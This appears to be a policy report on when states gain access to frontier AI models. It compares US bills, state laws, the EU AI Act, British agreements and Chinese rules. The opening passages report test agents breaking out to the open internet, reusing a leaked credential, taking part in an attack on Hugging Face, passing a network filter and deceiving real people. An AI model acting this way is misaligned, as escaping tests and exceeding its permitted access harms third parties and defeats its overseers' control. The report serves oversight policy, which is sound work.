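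No agent broke out of AISI's test environment, because AISI had deliberately left the internet open to match what a capable attacker could do. It had also switched off the developers' filters. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reassess it quickly enough. Some tasks also contained errors that made them look impossible to solve within the rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reused an access credential that another company's agent had left in public. OpenAI points out that the agents had no explicit instructions on how they could use the internet.

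The test environments that Irregular supplied to Anthropic failed for a different reason, since nobody there had intended an open connection. Mandatory access would bring in more testers, and more contractors who build environments for them, creating more opportunities for similar mistakes. A government would also find it awkward to demand strict containment from companies after its own testers had failed at it.

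AISI replies that it exists to uncover exactly this behaviour before companies deploy more capable models widely. The reply has some merit, since the institute published an account of deceptive behaviour towards real people that it had never seen before. AISI also describes the evaluation as controlled, which is harder to accept because the agents acted over several days and AISI had no monitor watching the test as it ran. General security monitoring caught the traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped everything within an hour.

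AISI's record still looks fairly good beside the companies'. It noticed its incident within three days, while OpenAI needed about a week to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest case. Companies also run tests like these whether or not a government takes part. Anthropic's review alone covered 141,006 runs, compared with 122 in AISI's comparison. The rate of trouble was far higher at AISI, with 10 runs affected against Anthropic's six, but the two rates measure different things because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and counted failed attempts as well as breaches.

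Better design would remove part of the risk. AISI is adding finer network controls and live monitoring that can block an action, and it now requires a reason for any internet access. Anthropic suggests that clear instructions about which systems were in scope might have kept Claude off the internet. Officials can also examine some evidence without running the model. Anthropic found its three incidents by reading old transcripts, and a government that read training records and alerts could have learned of OpenAI's trouble in May without giving any agent a new chance to escape.

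Testing earlier adds a risk, because testers may be handling versions with less safety training. Anthropic's unreleased research model stopped on its own once it recognised a real target, but it had already been through safety training. A checkpoint from the middle of post-training might not have stopped.

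## When does access begin under United States agreements, laws and bills?

As of early December 2026, no American law requires developers to let officials examine a model at any stage. Federal testing is voluntary for companies and happens around release. California requires companies to report on the risks of models they use internally, and New York will do so from January 2027, but companies write the reports themselves and officials get no access to the models. Among the bills in Congress, a Senate bill from September 2025 could start access earliest, because officials could demand a model's weights whether or not the company planned to release it. A House bill from November 2026 would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models, but only before release. Several other proposals would leave most of the examining to private evaluators.

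The table lists the arrangements already adopted first, then the bills and drafts. None of the bills has passed either chamber.

| Instrument | Status | Trigger | What the state receives | Is a model used only internally covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Voluntary, in operation since August 2024 | Public release (access before and after) | Access to the model, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Only if the company offers it |
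| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary; framework finished in August 2026 but unpublished in mid-October | Sharing with trusted partners (access up to 30 days before) | Access to models that pass a classified cyber threshold | No |
| California SB 53 | In force | Every three months for internal use; release for a public report | Risk summaries and incident reports | Yes, by report |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California | Risk summaries and incident reports | Yes, by report |
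| Illinois SB 315 | State statute | Audits from 2028 | Disclosures similar to California's, plus audits | Probably, by report |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S.2938) | In a Senate committee since September 2025 | A request from the Energy Secretary, possibly as early as training | Code, training data, weights and test results | Probably, with full access |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced 10 November 2026; in two House committees | First release, and release after a substantial change | NSA access to the model and to information on training and tests | No |
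| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July 2026; in committee | Release for a public report; fixed intervals for internal use | Risk summaries, incident reports and private verifiers' findings | Yes, by report and private verifier |
| Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act | Summary of 19 November 2026; no bill text a week later | Adds the use of AI systems to build new models | Disclosures and audits | Yes, for those systems |
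| Anthropic's draft bill | Pitched to lawmakers by October 2026 | Periodic evaluation | Private evaluators' warnings of imminent risk | Apparently |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Introduced 23 July 2026; in committee | An incident outside structured testing | Incident reports; inspection after a shutdown order | Perhaps, if the company also sells a large system |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline of 19 November 2026 | Not given in the announcement | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Not given in the announcement |
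| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September 2026; no text | Release | Undecided, because negotiators disagree about who should test | Unclear |

### Federal testing before release

The agreements with CAISI provide for access to models before and after public release, but NIST's public description of them includes no duty to give access to models that a company uses only internally.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a second voluntary scheme, but accounts differ on when access would begin. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. ML Strategies, a government-relations firm, describes the window as up to 30 days before broader release. The difference matters for a model like Mythos Preview, which went to selected partners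 and never to the public. If the order had applied at the time and the window came before sharing with partners, government access could have begun on 8 March, twelve days after Anthropic's staff started to use the model. If "broader release" means public release, there would have been no access window for Mythos Preview.

The scheme also covers only models that meet a cybersecurity threshold, which officials will set with classified benchmarks, according to ML Strategies. A model that is excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking would fall outside it, and a developer may be unable to tell on its own whether a model qualifies. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had finished the framework in August but had not published it. A month later, in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covered and whether it stopped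 companies from sharing models with other governments.

Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, although the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Washington has used more pressure than the order implies. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In September it reportedly instructed OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models. Companies under this pressure have good reason to give access early, but no fixed date by which they must do so. The September instruction, like the order, was tied to release.

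### Reports on internal use in state law

California's SB 53 applies even to models that never leave the company. Its definition of catastrophic risk, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, includes risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks. They must also send the state a summary every three months of any assessment they have made of the risks from internal use. Before passing the bill, lawmakers dropped a requirement to publish those assessments, so the summaries are confidential.

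New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. The New York State Senate's text requires a large developer to explain how it reviews risks when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", which the law does not define. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Kwon and Casper note that New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and requires developers to register. Registration identifies the companies to the state, but not the systems they run internally.

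Officials can check less with a report on internal use than with access to the model. Under either law the state gets the company's conclusions about risk but, as Kwon and Casper point out, not the evaluation data behind them. If a company reports that a model could not carry out a cyberattack, an official with access could remove the safeguards and test whether it can, while an official with only the summary could at most compare it with the company's earlier summaries.

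The company's misunderstandings also carry over into its reports. OpenAI's incident managers did not understand the agents' message board that responders found in June 2026, so a truthful summary written that month would probably have missed the danger. A government tester might have missed it too, but would have had a separate chance to notice it.

Reports can also come too late. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before release. If a company did the same with each new model and reported every 13 weeks, a report would fall due during those six weeks a little less than half the time. Otherwise, the state would first read about the model's internal use after outsiders already had it. Kwon and Casper add that neither law defines which changes to a system require a new disclosure between reports.

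Incident reports could fill some of the gap, but the state laws define incidents narrowly. The definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares these laws with a federal draft. The definitions also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape controls. The first escapes at OpenAI in May hurt nobody, so the company could reasonably have concluded that it had nothing to report.

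Studies disagree somewhat about how much the states can verify. Kwon and Casper found no independent verification mechanism in either law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, describes the approach as trusting companies to manage and disclose risks while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. But it concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Illinois followed California with SB 315, which adds independent audits from 2028. Audits are better evidence than a company's own summary, but the auditor rather than the state examines the company, on a schedule unrelated to when staff start using a new model.

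### Bills that would give officials the model

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a Department of Energy testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part in the programme and, on request, give the Energy Secretary the materials needed to run it, which may include code, training data and weights. A separate clause would forbid a company to deploy a system without meeting these duties. The bill defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access outside the developer's custody.

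Read literally, the bill would let the Secretary ask for the weights of a model that only a company's staff use, and would expose the company to fines for refusing. The fine, at least $1 million a day, applies to breaches of both the deployment ban and the duty to take part and hand over materials. That second duty does not depend on deployment, and the definition of a developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run". Kwon and Casper, however, read the bill as unenforceable against systems that a company uses only internally.

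Companies could still contest such a request. The bill applies to developers of systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and a company might claim that a research model it never sells is outside commerce. The bill also defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a company might claim that it has no obligations under the bill until a training run has passed that figure. The bill's reference to starting a training run weakens the second argument but does not rule it out.

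A more practical problem, which Kwon and Casper also identify, is that the Secretary must know about a model to ask for it. The bill does not require anyone to tell the government that a model exists. In California, by contrast, officials receive some information about internal use but have no right to access the model.

The Senate bill has no waiting period or pass mark either. A company that cooperates may release its model while the department is still testing it. The programme would collect evidence for Congress, and the Secretary would have 360 days from enactment to recommend a permanent system of oversight.

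The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would hold back a model's release while the NSA reviews it. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models, with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans, before initial release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment.

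A hold of this kind is triggered by release, but it may lead companies to give the government access earlier. If Anthropic had submitted Mythos Preview on 24 February, the day staff received it, a 30-day review would have ended on 26 March, before the limited release on 7 April. A 60-day review would have ended on 25 April and delayed the release to partners by 18 days. A company that wants to release on time therefore has a reason to submit its model as soon as it has a usable version. But the NSA would then be testing an early version, and later training could count as a substantial modification and start a second review. A company with no release planned would have neither this incentive nor a duty to submit its model.

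According to MeriTalk, the NSA's reviews under the bill would examine whether a model could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The reported list does not include a model's tendency to ignore its limits, which was the problem in the incidents of 2026. Reviewers might still find this tendency during cyber tests, as AISI did.

The hold also ends if the government fails to finish the review in time, and the company may then deploy. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised the same feature in a June proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI. It argued that such a rule can hold back releases only to the extent that the agency has the capacity to review them, so CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The same limit applies to the NSA, although it has more resources than CAISI.

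### The FRONTIER Act and private verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, sets a separate starting point for each duty. A large developer would have to register with the Commerce Department before it could develop, deploy or operate a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Registration would cover the company, its owners and its contacts, but not particular models. The developer would publish a report on the model at or before release. Every three months it would send the department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, as in California.

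The bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but it excludes cases where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find flaws in software they maintained, so its limited release to them would probably have counted as deployment. A company that described a similar group of partners as evaluators might be able to delay the report.

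Private verifiers would get much fuller access than the department. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the department. The verifier could ask for access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and its duties would explicitly cover internal use. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days if it decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

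Officials could order an extra assessment at any time, including after an incident or a significant change to a model, and could obtain the verifier's unredacted report and supporting materials. They could therefore have a model in internal use examined on request, but neither the reporting duties nor the verification duties would let them query it themselves. The department would have 180 days after enactment to write licensing rules, and existing companies would have a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, so the first assessment might come about eighteen months after enactment, or later.

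The department's power to intervene would go further than its access. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. The Secretary would depend heavily on reports from the company and its verifier to make such a finding about an unreleased model.

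The bill's definition of a reportable incident fits the events of 2026 better than the state definitions do. It includes loss of control of a model, even if no one is hurt or it happens during a test. A developer would have to report within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that such an incident had occurred. OpenAI might have owed the department a report about the agents that got out in May, although the bill does not define loss of control. The bill would also bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations for frontier models. The summary from Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

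Trahan has since changed her position on state laws. The revision she summarized on 19 November would keep those that protect people more and override only the weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the revision would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop further models largely without people. These duties would be triggered by what a model does inside a company, whether or not the company ever releases it. Their reach would depend largely on how much human work the definition allowed, since in August Anthropic's index rated none of its research work as fully autonomous. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

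Anthropic's own draft also relies on private evaluators. According to CNA, they would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess the company and its frontier models. If they found an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, they would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could ask a federal judge to halt the model's release or use. No other federal body could suspend development, deployment or internal use. The wording suggests that the court's power would extend to internal models. Because the evaluations would be periodic, they would not have to wait for a release. But unless other provisions require more, the evaluators would report only the gravest cases to the government. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

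People disagree about whether private evaluators can replace government officials. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry. Companies would probably be less afraid of secrets reaching the state if private evaluators examined their internal systems. That may be one reason why the two proposals that most clearly cover internal use, Trahan's and Anthropic's, both rely on private evaluators.

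### A shutdown bill and the unfinished drafts

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. Officials could audit the company or inspect its sites only after such an order, to check that it had obeyed, although they could also subpoena documents.

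Broadband Breakfast describes the covered systems as those a company offers to third parties, but the text is a little broader. To be covered, a company must offer others a system whose computing cost more than $100 million and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company's duty to be able to shut systems down then applies to "a covered technology" of the company, which is defined only by computing cost. An unreleased model might therefore count if the company also sells another large one. The department would have to revise the definitions every year, so it could explicitly include or exclude such models.

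The bill would probably still not cover the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it, because that attack began in an OpenAI evaluation and the bill excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The incident of 20 September, in which an agent in a training run got past an internet filter, would be more likely to count, unless a court treated training as structured testing.

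Two other proposals are too incomplete to show when access would begin. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes plans for safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, but gives no starting point for outside checks. Maloy said companies should show they have done their homework "before those systems go into wide use", which could mean public release or widespread use by staff.

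The Senate draft comes closer to starting access at release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill to let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test models, but the negotiators had not agreed on who would run the tests.

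The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. Lieu, who joins the House leadership in January, told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass his shutdown bill before then. He is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Trahan may advance her revision without Obernolte.

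## Do European, British and Chinese rules reach a model that is never released?

The American laws in force give officials reports about a model that stays inside the company, but not the model itself. The European Union's AI Act may go further. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose AI models and test them, but whether this power covers a model that a developer keeps in-house depends on a few provisions that no court has interpreted. In Britain, AISI gets an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. China's rules on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public.

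### In-house use under the AI Act

The Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is the model plus whatever lets people use it, such as an interface, tools and permissions. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to a company that places an AI system on the EU market or puts one into service there. It covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, only when a company places them on the EU market.

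This difference matters because, under Article 3(11), supplying a system "for own use in the Union" counts as putting it into service. A developer that gives its European staff a coding agent has therefore probably put a system into service. But the Commission's testing power applies to general-purpose models, as do the duties to assess large-scale risks and report serious incidents. None of these apply to an in-house model unless using it in-house somehow counts as placing it on the market.

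*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) describes two ways the EU's AI Act could reach a model that is never released. One is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The Act's definition covers supplying a model for use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge, and the EU's deforestation law counts use in a trader's own business as commercial. The Commission's guidelines also include a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of placing on the market. Pistillo doubts this reading because it would leave almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

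Pistillo finds the argument from Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, more persuasive. A model needs access to code, tools and computing power to do useful work inside a company, so the company has to build it into a system. When staff in the EU start using that system, the company has put it into service. Under Recital 97, a model that a company has built into its own system in this way "should be considered to be placed on the market". The Act then covers the model even though no customer has seen it. Pistillo adds that, under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover in-house systems built on weak, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

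The same recital has an exception, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect anyone's rights. Anthropic could hardly claim this exception for the model that writes most of its code. A research model used by a few staff fits it much better. The case is less clear for a model used in research towards a future model, because a company might argue that this research is not essential to any product it now sells.

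A recital also cannot override an article, although EU courts use recitals to interpret a law. A court could therefore hold that Article 2(1) excludes in-house models, whatever Recital 97 suggests. Kwon and Casper use the same reasoning as Pistillo and conclude that the Act would cover most general-purpose models in operational use inside companies, but they describe its key boundaries as untested.

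It is also unclear whether the Act reaches a model used only outside the EU. Pistillo's route requires use "in the Union", and a company could restrict a model to its American offices. Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, which might cover a system in California whose research results go to colleagues in Europe. But that clause, too, covers systems rather than models, and the Act does not define how much use in the EU is enough.

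### The research exemptions

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company has built and put to use only for scientific research. Pistillo reads this narrowly, so a general-purpose model that also writes product code would not qualify, because it has more than one purpose. Recital 25 separately mentions "product-oriented" research, which becomes subject to the Act once a company puts the resulting system into service.

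The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows definitions from EU chemicals law. Under that law, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not a system that makes a company's chips run more efficiently. Pistillo admits that the analogy is strained, because pure science can be done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and a finding from basic research can end up in the next commercial model.

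Article 2(8) is more relevant to the incidents of 2026. It excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo finds it unclear whether this covers everything from planning to post-training or only some of it. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was under test, so OpenAI could argue that the Act did not yet apply to it. The exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which probably doesn't cover an escape from a sealed environment.

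OpenAI could not make the same claim about GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model in the same test. Once a model falls under the Act, its developer must assess its risks over the whole lifecycle, including before release. The Commission could therefore ask how OpenAI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and so learn about the environment the unreleased model was running in.

This may explain a public disagreement reported in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, the lead negotiator of the Act, were arguing for new liability rules and complained that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the Commission could enforce the Act against any provider "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affected the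 EU's internal market. His claim is easy to defend for a model that reaches the market, but difficult to reconcile with Article 2(8) for one that never leaves testing.

Applied to the models discussed so far, the provisions give these results, none of which a court has confirmed.

| Model | Does the Act reach it? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol during the July test | Yes, if OpenAI sells it in the EU | Duties cover the whole lifecycle |
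| OpenAI's research model in the same test | Probably not | Article 2(8) exempts testing before first use |
| A coding model that only the developer's staff use, some of them in the EU | Probably | Recital 97, unless the company shows that the work is not essential to its products |
| The same model, with use restricted to American staff | Doubtful | The meaning of "in the Union" |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Unclear | Whether OpenAI built it for science alone, and whether anyone in the EU uses it |

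### Notification, model reports and evaluation

Under Article 52, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 operations of training compute, or of learning that it will. The threshold is a tenth of the figure in the American bills. Companies reserve their chips in advance, so the notice can fall due before training ends, but it gives officials no access to the model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a company that plans no release could argue that it has nothing to notify.

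The Code of Practice, a voluntary text that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, gives more detail. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta signed nothing, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements by other means.

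Signatories write a Model Report for each of their most capable models, with evaluation results and a description of what the model can do. Kwon and Casper point out that this duty applies only if the company places the model on the market. For a model that stays in-house, the Commission mainly gets the company's safety framework, which describes its procedures in general terms. It would also get reports of serious incidents, which the Code requires at any point in a model's life. Officials would then not know what the model could do.

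A report on a released model might reveal something about an unreleased one. Pistillo notes that companies must describe how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also outline how they intend to develop it further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. A company that relied on a stronger in-house model for that work would have to mention it, though perhaps only briefly. The Code also lists events that call for a new assessment, such as giving a model more tools, but the company decides whether a change is large enough to require one.

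Only Article 92 gives officials access to the model itself. The Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model when the company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate large-scale risks. It can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

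Article 92 does not tie evaluations to a particular event, so the Commission could in principle start one while only a company's staff were using the model. This makes it more flexible than any American arrangement in force. But it has the same weakness as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because officials have to know that a model exists before they can ask for it. They might learn of one from an insider. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission has set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers and may interview company staff during investigations.

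The Commission's strongest sanctions would also do little against a model that is never released. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Regnier telling reporters on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A company that has never put a model on the market loses nothing by a recall, so the Commission would have to rely on fines and on its power to require the company to reduce the risk.

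### What the Commission has done so far

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their test incidents before they told the public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, which cites Reuters. They did so voluntarily, days before the Commission's new powers took effect. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, then judged the companies' documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews also reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

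The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, says the requests were not simple, despite the title "Simple request for information", and that companies with the most capable models got extra questions about their safety duties. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other covered training data and copyright, and went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries.

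The safety questions could cover unreleased models, since both companies' incidents involved such models. But requesting documents gives a regulator much less access than testing a model. Mondaq describes an evaluation under Article 92 as the possible next step, and no such evaluation had become public by early December.

The Commission is preparing for one. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reports that the Commission is building secure environments to test advanced models itself and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing. It employs about 125 people after adding 38 in July, which Benifei thinks is far too few for the risks involved. AISI has a comparable number of technical staff for testing and research alone, while the AI Office also handles copyright and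 transparency.

### Britain's access by agreement

Britain has no law on frontier models, but AISI's voluntary agreements can in principle cover models that the AI Act does not. A developer may give AISI access to a research model it will never sell, without anyone having to decide whether the model is on the market. The published practice is narrower. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* describes AISI as routinely testing advanced models before public release.

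In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American officials had tested them, according to Mint, citing Politico. A senior US official said that Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first, and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. That week the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was at the United Nations arguing for AISI to take a leading role in AI safety.

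By then AISI already lacked access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of American organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee earlier in September, but said AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again give AISI models before release without going against the White House. The two press reports are a little over two weeks apart. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for six weeks before its partners got it, so a block of that length could take up more than a third of the time available for testing.

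A British law with an early starting point would not necessarily have prevented this. The EU has such powers, but it still took months to test Anthropic's Mythos after American export control orders, according to The New Indian Express. An EU official conceded that this could happen again. A law can set when a company owes access, but if the company's own government forbids it to hand over the model, the company must break one law or the other. Only the United States could set a starting point for American companies without that conflict.

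### China's limit to public services

China's main instrument is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued with six other bodies in July 2023. Article 2 applies them to services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public within China. It exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there.

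These measures therefore clearly exempt a model that never leaves its developer, whereas the AI Act leaves room for dispute about such a model. They apparently also exempt a model that a Chinese company offers only to customers abroad. They do not refer to training compute or dangerous capabilities, so the exemption covers very powerful in-house models as well as weak ones.

Officials have fairly extensive powers once a service is public. Providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. During an inspection, a provider must explain its training data and how its algorithms work, and give technical help. Much of the text concerns what a service may generate, including a ban on content that threatens state power or national unity. Covering only public services makes sense for that purpose, because a model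 that only engineers use can't spread forbidden content to the public. But the measures give the authorities no right to examine an unreleased model that might break out of a test or speed up the building of its successor.

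## What speaks for starting at release?

American lawmakers who would start government access at release choose nearly the same point as China's measures do, but they worry about misuse by whoever gets the model.

Josh Gottheimer introduced the American AI Security Act with Mike Lawler. When the White House chose a voluntary scheme in June, he said Anthropic's conduct over Mythos had shown that good companies will cooperate quickly, but that the country can't count on every company to do so (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He wants dangerous models to go to the government and to operators of critical infrastructure before the public gets them, through a process that "can't be bureaucratic" but "shouldn't be optional". He also says the aim is to deploy AI safely, not to stop it, as New Jersey 101.5 reports in *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful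 models go public*.

Others have also chosen release as the starting point. Hawley and Blumenthal presented their Senate bill as requiring models to be tested before they reach the marketplace, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, although its text may go further. In May, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the administration to screen models before public release and deny government contracts to those that fail, CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reports. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes two company proposals from June. OpenAI's would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but would not give the government power to block them. Anthropic's, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse deployments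 that fail.

These advocates mostly argue about whether testing should be compulsory and how much power should come with it. They tend to assume that testing should start at release, but there are good reasons for that choice.

### The advantages of a public, late event

Outsiders can see when a model is released. An official can compare the models on sale with those that companies have submitted, and customers or competitors would soon point out a missing one. If access starts at release, nobody has to decide when an experiment by staff becomes internal use, the question that makes the European rules so uncertain for in-house models.

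Testers at release can also examine the model together with its safeguards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. A tester with both can estimate what the model is able to do and how much of that an ordinary user could access. An earlier checkpoint is a poor substitute because developers add much of the protection late. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes new classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is producing it, and other systems that look for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations.

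OpenAI could also forecast how the nearly finished GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in ordinary use. It took past ChatGPT conversations, had the model write a new final reply to each, and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break OpenAI's harassment policy. When OpenAI checked the method on the previous model, its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

That figure also shows why the number of users matters. At 8.6 per 100,000, a hundred thousand replies to a company's staff would include about nine violations, and a billion replies to the public would include 86,000. Harassment is far from catastrophic, but more users also means more people trying to plan a cyberattack or make a pathogen, and the company knows its staff much better than its customers. METR argues against relying on release tests, but accepts that they can prevent many harms of this kind, including cybercrime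 through a model's public interface and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction.

Finally, a duty that starts at release doesn't interfere with earlier research. Engineers can train a model, find that it performs poorly and delete it without telling an official. The duty also applies to few companies if lawmakers limit it to large ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation would cover only companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI.

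Releases are not that rare, however. In September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on the 1st and Claude Opus 5.5 on the 22nd, the same day OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. GPT-6 Astra had gone to its first customers on the 3rd. If the companies had submitted each model 30 days before launch, the NSA would have been reviewing all five from 23 August to 1 September. Some might have fallen below the bill's threshold, but these two companies alone could have kept the reviewers busy for most of two months.

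### How long testers have had

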